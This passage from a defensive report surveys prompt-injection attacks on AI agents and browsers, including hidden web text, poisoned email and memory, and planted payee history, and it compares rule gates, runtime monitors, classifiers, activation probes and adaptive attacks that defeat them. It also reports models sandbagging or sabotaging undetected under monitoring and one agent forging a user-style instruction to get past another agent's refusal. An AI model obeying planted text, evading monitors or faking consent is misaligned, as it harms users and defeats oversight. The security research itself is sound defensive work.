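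Adversa AI, a security vendor, lists several others from that month. Hidden text on a web page made Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, rewrite its own settings and start a program the attacker chose. In ChatGPT, a single phishing link could create a new agent with access to the victim's connected accounts and with approvals switched off. Another attack plants text in an agent's long-term memory, and the text takes effect in a later session. An operator who examined only the session where the harm occurred would not see the text being planted.

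In August, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers, including those from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026), an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to carry out an attack, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

### Injection on the open web

Researchers can also search for planted instructions without waiting for a victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions, then checked the matches. It confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

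Site owners themselves had placed about 81% of the injections in the crawl, often to deter or identify AI bots or to promote their business, and most of the injections were not attempts at theft. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person who visited the page to check on an agent would not see them.

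The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. An agent with access to email or payments might behave differently, and could do more damage if it complied.

Google also searched public web crawls for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few injections aimed at stealing data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Still, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. By July, the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino,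 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

Both web searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss an instruction written like ordinary business text. Neither could cover private email, the entry point for EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and Google's covered little social media, where the attack on Grok took place. Both searches counted only planted instructions, so they don't show how many agents obeyed them.

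### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the gap in Copilot's log and the browser flaws, and they reconstructed the attack on Cline. A customer noticed Alibaba's prompts. Researchers look for flaws in popular products and have good reason to publish them, while a successful thief has strong reason to keep quiet. The number of published cases therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking and where.

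If only Cline and Grok count as attacks with clear victims, then two such attacks are publicly known. The total would be about four if half of all such attacks become public, and about 200 if one in a hundred does. The evidence here doesn't show which estimate is closer.

Data theft is probably underrepresented among the known cases because it is harder to notice. The two attacks had publicly visible results. One ended in a software release that thousands of people downloaded, and the other in a transfer on a public blockchain. A missing payment also gets noticed eventually, because the supplier asks about it. Copying a mailbox leaves every email in place, so nobody finds anything missing.

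Few serious attacks may have been reported partly because few happened. Google's results suggest that criminals had not adopted the better techniques on the open web by early 2026. The security companies that publish demonstrations of attacks often sell defenses against them. Their demonstrations are good evidence that an attack can work without the customer noticing, but they don't show how often this happens.

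Planting fake secrets and waiting for someone to use them can reveal leaks without relying on anyone's logs. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that strangers visited the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos was looking for leaks at AI providers, not for prompt injection, but the wholesaler could also put a fake password in its accounts mailbox. If someone tried to use it, the wholesaler would know that mail had leaked, though not which agent or message was responsible.

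The table compares the main cases. Only the Cline and Grok attacks had confirmed victims of injection.

| Case | What the agent or service did | What user and operator could see | Records and who held them | Who found it, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | Sent internal data out through an image link | A normal answer, perhaps a broken image | The email, in the customer's mailbox; the image request, at Microsoft's Teams service | Aim Labs; about five months from report to publication |
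| ShadowLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | Sent mailbox data to an attacker's web address | A normal summary; nothing on the company network | The email, in the customer's mailbox; any record of the web request, at OpenAI | Radware; about three months from report to publication |
| Copilot audit log gap, 2025 (logging flaw) | Read files without a log entry | A correct summary; an empty log | No audit entry; chat history incomplete | Bargury, then Pistachio a year later; fixed six weeks after the second report |
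| Cline, 2026 (real attack) | Followed a bug report and opened a route to publishing credentials | A closed report titled "user error"; odd failures in nightly runs | Run logs on GitHub; the deleted report, in an independent archive | Khan and Bargury; about three weeks from the attack to Bargury's account |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 (real attack) | Transferred cryptocurrency to an attacker | Public reply and transfer | The transfer, on a public blockchain; the original message deleted | Finder and delay not reported |
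| Claude for Chrome, 2026 (demonstration) | Read email and documents after a fake click | Nothing, if set to act without asking | Not reported | Manifold Security; still unfixed after nearly seven weeks |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 (real prompts, no known victim) | Cloud service asked agents for local data | Errors and instructions in tool results | The prompt, in the customer's tool output; any data received, at Alibaba | A customer; within days |
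| WorkOS, 2026 (real breach, no injection) | Copied customer records | A jump in queries | Query records, at WorkOS | WorkOS; five days after first access |

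## What can rules applied to tool calls catch?

An agent that hides a payment from the clerk still has to ask the harness to make it. The operator can check that request, and the check works the same way whatever the agent later tells the user. If ordinary code applies a fixed rule, planted text can't create an exception to it. But a rule covers only what its author anticipated, and it can use only the information in the call or the record of the run.

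### Checking one call at a time

The simplest rules apply to a single tool call before it runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that pauses each call and extracts all the text in its arguments, including deeply nested text. The gate compares this text with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as extra database commands in a query or the location of a password file. It then applies the operator's policies, which might forbid the agent to delete database records. The gate allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a human reviewer, who has five minutes to decide while the agent waits.

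In the developers' tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing an OR condition, which matches one of the patterns used to detect SQL injection. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes at least a second to respond.

At 1.2% per call, the wholesaler's run of 340 calls would produce about four false alarms. The actual number would depend on how many calls resembled those six queries. The operator could relax the pattern for the tool that causes most of the false alarms.

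Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but this is weak evidence that it would block new ones, because the developers took the attacks from published techniques and the patterns target the same well-known categories. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until no pattern matches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar variants and that it can't stop calls made outside the software it monitors. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also developed Aegis, cite the results as evidence that such a gate is practical, but state that the results don't show it solves agent safety.

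Other filters have done much worse on other tests. According to *Governed MCP* (2026), a pattern-matching filter used alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. Rules may also fail when the agent gets different tools. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of hand-written rules that block changes to anything the user's task hasn't authorised. The rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing when applied to another, because a rule about posting to a Slack channel doesn't apply to a tool that sends email.

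The invoice fraud would probably pass a gate like Aegis. The call that replaces a supplier's bank details contains a supplier number and an account number, and neither looks like an attack. The call is suspicious only because of how the agent got the account number.

### Rules over the history of a run

A rule can take earlier events into account if a monitor keeps the history of the run. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of them forbids destructive actions without earlier approval:

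□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every action a", the arrow means "only if", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". In words, the agent may take a destructive action only if someone approved it earlier. The monitor raises an alarm when it finds the opposite:

destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

This describes a destructive action with no earlier approval. Four more rules of the same form cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

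In one recorded run in the study, the agent makes four calls: it searches a database, reads a record, asks for confirmation of a deletion and deletes the record. The monitor ignores the first two calls and raises no alarm at the fourth because it counts the third as an approval.

The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks while reading data that may contain planted instructions. In runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no defences switched on, the five rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the harmless runs is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were so few of them. Across the 22 models with undefended runs in the benchmark, the rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between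 17% and 35% of harmless runs.

The approval part of the rules had no effect in this test. AgentDojo's user gives one instruction at the start and never approves anything later, so every deletion, payment or outgoing email triggered an alarm. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results. The false alarm rate therefore depended on how often harmless runs involved the same actions as an attack. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

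The monitor recognised actions and approvals by looking for keywords in tool names. One approval keyword was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also appears in "Slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in that run. After the researchers fixed this and a few similar errors, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%. Even with the right keywords, one approval covers every later action in the run, so a user who agreed to delete a file would also have silenced the alarm for a later bank transfer.

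An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. Kekatos and colleagues compared the first alarm with the final harmful call in each successful attack:

| First alarm | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 | 52.4% |
| At that call | 342 | 17.7% |
| Never | 577 | 29.9% |

When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call. That is enough time for software to pause the run, but not for a person who reads alarms at the end of the day to step in. The rules also fire on many harmless runs, so the user's own task, rather than the attack, probably triggered some of the early alarms. In those cases, a reviewer who checked only the flagged call would have found a legitimate action and might have let the run continue.

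The researchers replayed old records and did not stop any agent. The rules detected 70.1% of the attacks in those records but might prevent fewer in live use, because an agent could try another route after a refusal.

### Two runs with the same calls

Two AgentDojo banking runs show what a more specific rule can add. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the lookup shows earlier dealings with that supplier's account, and the agent sends the money to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the agent sends the money to an account number that appears only in the email.

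A rule that looks only at which tools the agent used, and in what order, can't distinguish these runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule about the payee's provenance, meaning the recorded origin of the account number. The monitor raises an alarm when:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

The rule matches when the agent sends money to a payee that has not appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in account data.

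| Rule, on GPT-4o's banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any unapproved financial action | 79.2% | 44% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24% |

An alarm is 1.8 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run with the first rule, and 2.9 times as likely with the payee rule. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the payee rule clearly reduces false alarms, since it removed 75 and added none across 700 harmless banking runs by all the models.

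A similar rule for email, which fires when the recipient is not in the user's contacts, helped less. It cut false alarms in the office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%.

### Planting a false history

The payee rule is only as accurate as the monitor's list of known payees, which the monitor builds from text in the recorded run. Some of that text comes from strangers. To test this weakness, the researchers added one line to each run that the rule had flagged, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine account entry. This removed the alarm in 94% of the 403 banking runs, and the same method removed the email rule's alarm in 99% of 203 runs. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect.

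A stricter rule closed the gap by counting a payee as known only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent itself had made, such as a request for past transactions. A line in an email doesn't count, whatever its format. None of the planted lines worked against this version, which flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as the earlier one. The two versions perform identically on runs without planted history, so an operator who tested only with ordinary data would see no reason to prefer the safer one.

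The fix doesn't help if an attacker can fake a matching lookup or change the data that the lookup returns. At the wholesaler, the hijacked assistant could replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's, do a genuine lookup of the supplier, and pay the account it finds.

Kekatos and colleagues also propose that a payee count as known only if it was known before the session began, that an approval name the exact payee and amount, and that a new payee require explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

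### Blocking calls while the agent works

Other researchers have applied similar rules to live agents. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules, which ordinary code then applied to each call. The banking rules let the agent pay only people named by the user or listed in the transaction history. The agent could take a new password only from the user's own messages and could change nothing unless the user had asked for a change.

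| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

Even with the gate in place, hijacked agents tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 attacked banking runs. The gate blocked the call every time. Each blocked call also gives the operator a reason to look for planted text.

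The zero for banking leaves out some unauthorised payments. In eight of the 288 runs, the agent diverted an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one of those, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent a known payee $40,000 in four instalments. The benchmark counted these attacks as failures because the attacker gained nothing, but the account holder still lost the money.

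The gate also blocked a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the lost work to tasks like this, where the agent must act on something it read. Slack tasks often require this, which explains why so few could still be completed. The wholesaler has the same problem with the first invoice from every new supplier.

Sometimes a rule does nothing. Yu and colleagues found that in an earlier version of the Slack rules, the system had attached a check for unknown recipients to tools that lacked the field it checked. The check never refused a call, and all 15 successful Slack attacks on that version passed through a rule with this fault. Another draft rule blocked too much. It required customers to log in before the agent did anything, so it also blocked the tools for logging in. When no call breaks a rule, an operator can't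 tell whether the rule works, so they should test each rule with a call that it ought to block.

LeanGuard, a gate for live agents (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, *LEANGUARD*, 2026), keeps approval records outside the agent's control, so planted text can't create an approval by claiming that the customer has agreed. Each approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. The developers also proved mathematically that the software applies its rules as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones, or that the software receives accurate data about accounts and customers.

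In tests with five small models, LeanGuard cut the success rate of attacks through planted content from 22.3% to 3.8%, and of attacks in the user's own request from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents also completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%, because the test set-up gave them permission to read data but not to change anything. They completed about 75% of telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, with or without LeanGuard. Attacks are likely to succeed more often against an agent that has to make payments, because its operator must permit some changes.

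Gates of this kind also depend on every relevant action passing through them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which three tools for storing records bypassed a rule on where records could go. In another test, a forged authorisation satisfied a rule. The wholesaler could check every call to its payment tool and still lose money if the assistant can also open the bank's website in a browser.

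### How many alarms are real?

Successful hijackings are probably rare in everyday use, so with a false alarm rate of 29.3%, nearly all alarms would be false. Suppose the wholesaler's agent completes 10,000 runs and an attacker hijacks ten of them. At the AgentDojo rates, the five general rules would flag about seven of the hijacked runs and 29.3% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 2,927. Of the roughly 2,930 alarms, only about one in 420 would be real.

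The same calculation works for other monitors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one called Agent-Sentry. This monitor compares an agent's actions with those in past runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends unclear cases to a language model. In two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

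| Monitor | Hijacked runs flagged, of 10 | Harmless runs flagged, of 9,990 | Alarms per real hijacking found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 7 | about 2,930 | about 420 |
| Payee rule (banking runs only) | 7 | about 2,400 | about 340 |
| Agent-Sentry | 9 | about 490 | about 50 |

These numbers depend on the benchmark tasks and on the assumed ten hijackings. An operator's own work may trigger more or fewer alarms. If a more robust model reduced the hijackings to one, the number of false alarms would hardly change, and a reviewer would have to check about 4,200 alarms for each real case that the general rules caught.

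If each alarm took five minutes to check, the general rules would create about 245 hours of work, or six working weeks, to find seven hijackings. The rules would miss three others, and the reviewer would probably miss some of the seven, since someone who has just dismissed 400 harmless alarms is unlikely to examine the next one closely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that wears out, and weighs missed dangers against false alarms when choosing which actions to send to a person. Its simulated reviewers were language models, so it doesn't show how quickly real people tire.

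Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls automatically. For an operator of any size, the rules may not be suitable even for selecting runs. With seven real alarms, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of all alarms to be real.

A narrow rule about a rare event is more likely to succeed. The wholesaler pays suppliers all day, so a rule that flags payments is almost useless. Existing suppliers seldom change their bank details, so a rule that holds the first payment after such a change would delay few legitimate payments. The clerk could then phone the supplier on a number from an old contract to check whether the change is genuine. This would take a few minutes and be more reliable than reading the log, however thoroughly.

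### Harm in the text

Rules on tool calls can't catch harm in what the agent writes. In some of LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, the attacker only needed the agent to give the user a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and 30.2% with it. In four of the five travel attacks that succeeded against Yu and colleagues' gate, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which it could do without calling a tool.

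Rules about actions also do poorly on records where the danger is mostly in the content. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that includes privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is barely better than chance.

Data can also leak through the agent's answer, as it did through an image link in the EchoLeak demonstration. A rule that checked only tool calls would not have caught this. The operator would have needed a separate check on links and images in answers.

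Even when there is a tool call, the harm may be in a part the rule doesn't check. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to send an email to a particular address. Planted text made the agent send the user's passport and credit card numbers to the same address. The email complied with the policy because the user had named the recipient. To stop it, a monitor would have had to recognise that the user had never asked to send those numbers.

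## Can other models or the agent's own reasoning reveal a hijacking?

Stopping the email with the passport number would have required judging what the user wanted, which a fixed rule can't do. A monitor that uses a language model, or a smaller classifier trained on examples, can attempt that judgement. There are four main kinds of these monitors, which differ in what they take as input.

| Monitor | What it reads | Extra cost | Who can run it |
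|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Emails, web pages and other tool results | A small model's work on each result | Anyone who controls the harness |
| Task-alignment check | The user's request and the proposed action | A model query for each action | Anyone who controls the harness |
| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning, usually with its tool calls | A model that reads whole runs | The model provider, or an operator that hosts an open model |
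| Activation probe | The numbers inside the model as it processes text | Almost none | The model provider, or an operator that hosts an open model |

The wholesaler could add the first two monitors to its own harness. The other two need the model's raw reasoning and internal numbers, which the wholesaler normally can't see because it rents the model.

### Scanning what the agent reads

An input classifier scores each tool result for how much it resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the harness can withhold the text, stop the run or trigger a slower second check. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build such a classifier, which is to fine-tune a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

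Google's Chrome browser, whose agent can browse for the user, has a classifier of this kind. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is working and prevents actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Parker acknowledges that it can't flag everything.

Business mail is full of harmless instructions, such as "please pay within 30 days" or "note our new address". Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count a text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested, so a classifier that sees the text but not the request has to guess whether it is an injection. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf classifier from Protect AI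 against harmless examples chosen to be difficult. Given one injection and one harmless text, the classifier scored the injection higher 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless texts, it caught 62.5% of injections.

A filter can catch more attacks if the operator adjusts its threshold for the application. Kale and Vishwanath trained a very simple filter, which scores a tool result only by its words, on some of the simulated applications in the AgentDojo benchmark and tested it on others. With the threshold from the training applications, the filter flagged 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. When they reset the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's ordinary tool results, it flagged 87% of those attacks. Resetting the threshold required no examples of attacks, so the wholesaler could do the same with a few weeks of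 ordinary invoices.

Even a 1% false alarm rate produces three or four false alarms in a run of 340 tool results. That is too many for the clerk to review, but another model can check them. Kale and Vishwanath report that such a check takes about one second per item, so checking the alarms would add only a few seconds to the run.

### Checking actions against the user's task

Chrome also checks the agent's proposed actions with a separate model built with Gemini, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic. The critic receives a description of each action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If not, the critic blocks the action and returns feedback so the main model can plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

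The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. Parker concedes that the critic therefore has less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is also a simpler job. A variant of the critic decides whether the agent may visit a new site, and Chrome asks the user to confirm purchases, payments and messages.

At the wholesaler, a critic like this would probably block an attempt to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, since processing invoices doesn't require that. The change of bank details would be harder to catch, because updating supplier records is part of the assistant's job and the evidence that this update is fraudulent is in the PDF, which the critic can't see. If the wholesaler let the critic read the PDF, the planted text could mislead it as well as the agent.

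Parker gives no detection or false alarm rates for the critic. Anthropic has published results for a related design called auto mode, now the default in its coding agent. One layer inspects tool results for injections, and the other blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. In the browser test mentioned earlier, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 without these safeguards, and none succeeded with them. Against the earlier Fable 5, 6.04% succeeded without the safeguards, and a single attempt succeeded with them.

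Those attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to auto mode. Both layers were also on together, so the test doesn't show how much the check on tool calls contributed.

A defence called MELON compares two runs of the model. It records the agent's tool calls in the first run, then replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the same tool results and runs the model again. If the second run produces one of the same tool calls, the call probably came from something the agent read rather than from the user. An operator could do this with a rented model, but would have to pay for the second run.

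### Reading the agent's reasoning

A second model can search the agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of Astra for misaligned behaviour when tools are involved, which takes significant computing power. The system is modelled on one that OpenAI uses internally, which monitors full runs, including the reasoning, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

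An agent's reasoning can reveal problems that a log of its actions doesn't show. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a code review, but the second agent refused without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 noted in its reasoning that the second agent had refused because a message from a fellow agent isn't consent. It then started a new agent with an instruction written as if the user had typed it. Anyone who saw only that instruction could have mistaken it for the user's own. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

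A hijacked agent's reasoning may contain no such clue. Ye and colleagues found that models can treat planted text as their own reasoning if it has the right style. Such an agent might write that the supplier's details have changed and need updating, just as it would after a genuine notice from the supplier. The monitor would have to compare the reasoning with the user's request and the source of the new details.

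OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes sabotage a task, without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be. But if a monitor relies on reasoning that has become less revealing, some of the drop could come from missed cases.

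Anthropic reports a similar trend. Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model's reasoning may become harder to monitor. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was also the best at completing a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it.

These tests cover agents that misbehave on their own or because a tester told them to, so they don't show how often hijackings are detected. They are still relevant because planted text can also tell an agent to hide what it is doing.

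An operator that receives only a summary of the agent's reasoning can still give it to a monitor along with the tool calls, but the summary may omit the sentence that would have revealed the hijacking.

### Probes on a model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect a particular property, such as the presence of an injection. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

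score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold. Developers find w and b by training the probe on labelled examples. The model already computes x, so the probe adds very little computation.

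Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of using a language model as the classifier. They were looking for users who ask for help with cyberattacks, not for injections, but theirs is one of the most detailed accounts of probes for a commercial model. They compared several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts and classified them:

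| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Long prompts matter for agents because every tool call adds to the prompt. A basic probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changed the average. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

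The researchers also combined the two methods, with the probe deciding the clear cases and Flash handling the 8% in between. This gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse in Gemini, and OpenAI added activation classifiers for the same purpose with GPT-5.6. Such a probe works only for the model and policy it was built for, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes about its own, so an operator who switches models has to train a new one.

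For injections, the best public evidence on false alarms comes from Kale and Vishwanath, who trained probes on six open models using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. Standard probes looked almost perfect on the usual test, scoring an attack above a harmless case 97% to 100% of the time. But a classifier with no access to the model's internals did nearly as well, at 91% to 98%, using only seven numbers such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. Injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable points and usually make the text longer, so a probe can score well without detecting the injection itself.

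The researchers therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. They also tried harmless notices in the same format as an attack, and ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Standard probes flagged most of these. The false alarms fell sharply when the researchers added matching harmless examples to the training data:

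| Harmless cases flagged (median of six models) | Standard training | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| Ordinary instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

These figures use a default threshold of 0.5, which leads to many second checks. In a projection where 1% of tool results contain an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million results to a second check, and the improved probe would send 74,000. At one second each, these checks would take 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the improved one.

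At a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of ordinary tool results in the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. In applications that neither probe had seen, they caught 82% and 80%. When the threshold was set using the new application's own traffic, the simple word filter caught 87% and the improved probe caught 74%. An operator without access to activations may therefore lose less than it seems, at least against the benchmark's fixed attacks, although the filter was weaker against plain-text attacks that lacked the usual formatting.

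Kale and Vishwanath trained their probe to detect that the agent had just read an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. At the wholesaler, the clerk would learn from an alarm which PDF to look at, but not whether the assistant had changed any bank details.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text until it works. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

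Four of the 12 were input classifiers, which the researchers tested on 80 AgentDojo cases. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Against MELON, the success rate was 76% when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when it did. The human participants beat every challenge in the competition.

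The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers large amounts of computing power. The automated attacker could also see the classifier's score after each attempt. The fraudster who emails the wholesaler an invoice would not see these scores, but could practise on any publicly available filter. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but not sufficient as a defence.

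Probes are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a probe on a small open model caught all the plain injections at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 47.5% after an attacker with full access to the model had optimised the text against it. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Developers have since made adaptive testing part of their own evaluations. Anthropic cites the paper by Nasr and colleagues in warning that fixed tests can give false security, and it reports results against an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the coding tests described earlier, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the classifiers that cut its success rate were injection probes:

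| Claude model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded, without and with probes | Scenarios breached at least once, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% → 15.8% | 36 → 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four in five of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only about one in five on Sonnet 5. On every model, an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in nearly every scenario. The results don't include how many harmless tool results the probes flagged, so an operator can't tell how much work the probes would interrupt.

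OpenAI has put more emphasis on the model itself. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained its models to resist it. In the company's tests with planted content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. GPT-Red was used in both the training and the tests, so an attacker with a different approach might succeed more often. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The results since Nasr and colleagues' paper fit both claims.

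### Combining monitors

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat two layers independently, one that checks incoming data and one that checks outgoing actions. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when the misses are unrelated, and 20% when both layers miss the same ones.

The text that halved the detection rate of the probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* barely affected Protect AI's classifier, which caught 60.0% of injections instead of 62.5%. This is a reason to combine the two, but the attacker in that test was trying to beat only the probe. Nasr and colleagues attacked whole systems and succeeded even when several detectors worked together. Combining detectors therefore helps most against an attacker who doesn't know about all of them.

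How the monitors are combined also matters. If a lightweight filter passes only suspicious items to a second model, the second check removes false alarms but can't catch attacks that the filter missed. If each monitor can stop the agent on its own, as Chrome's page classifier and critic can, an attack has to get past both, but false alarms from either one interrupt the user. The first arrangement suits an operator whose main problem is too many alarms, and the second suits one that can't tolerate a single bad payment.

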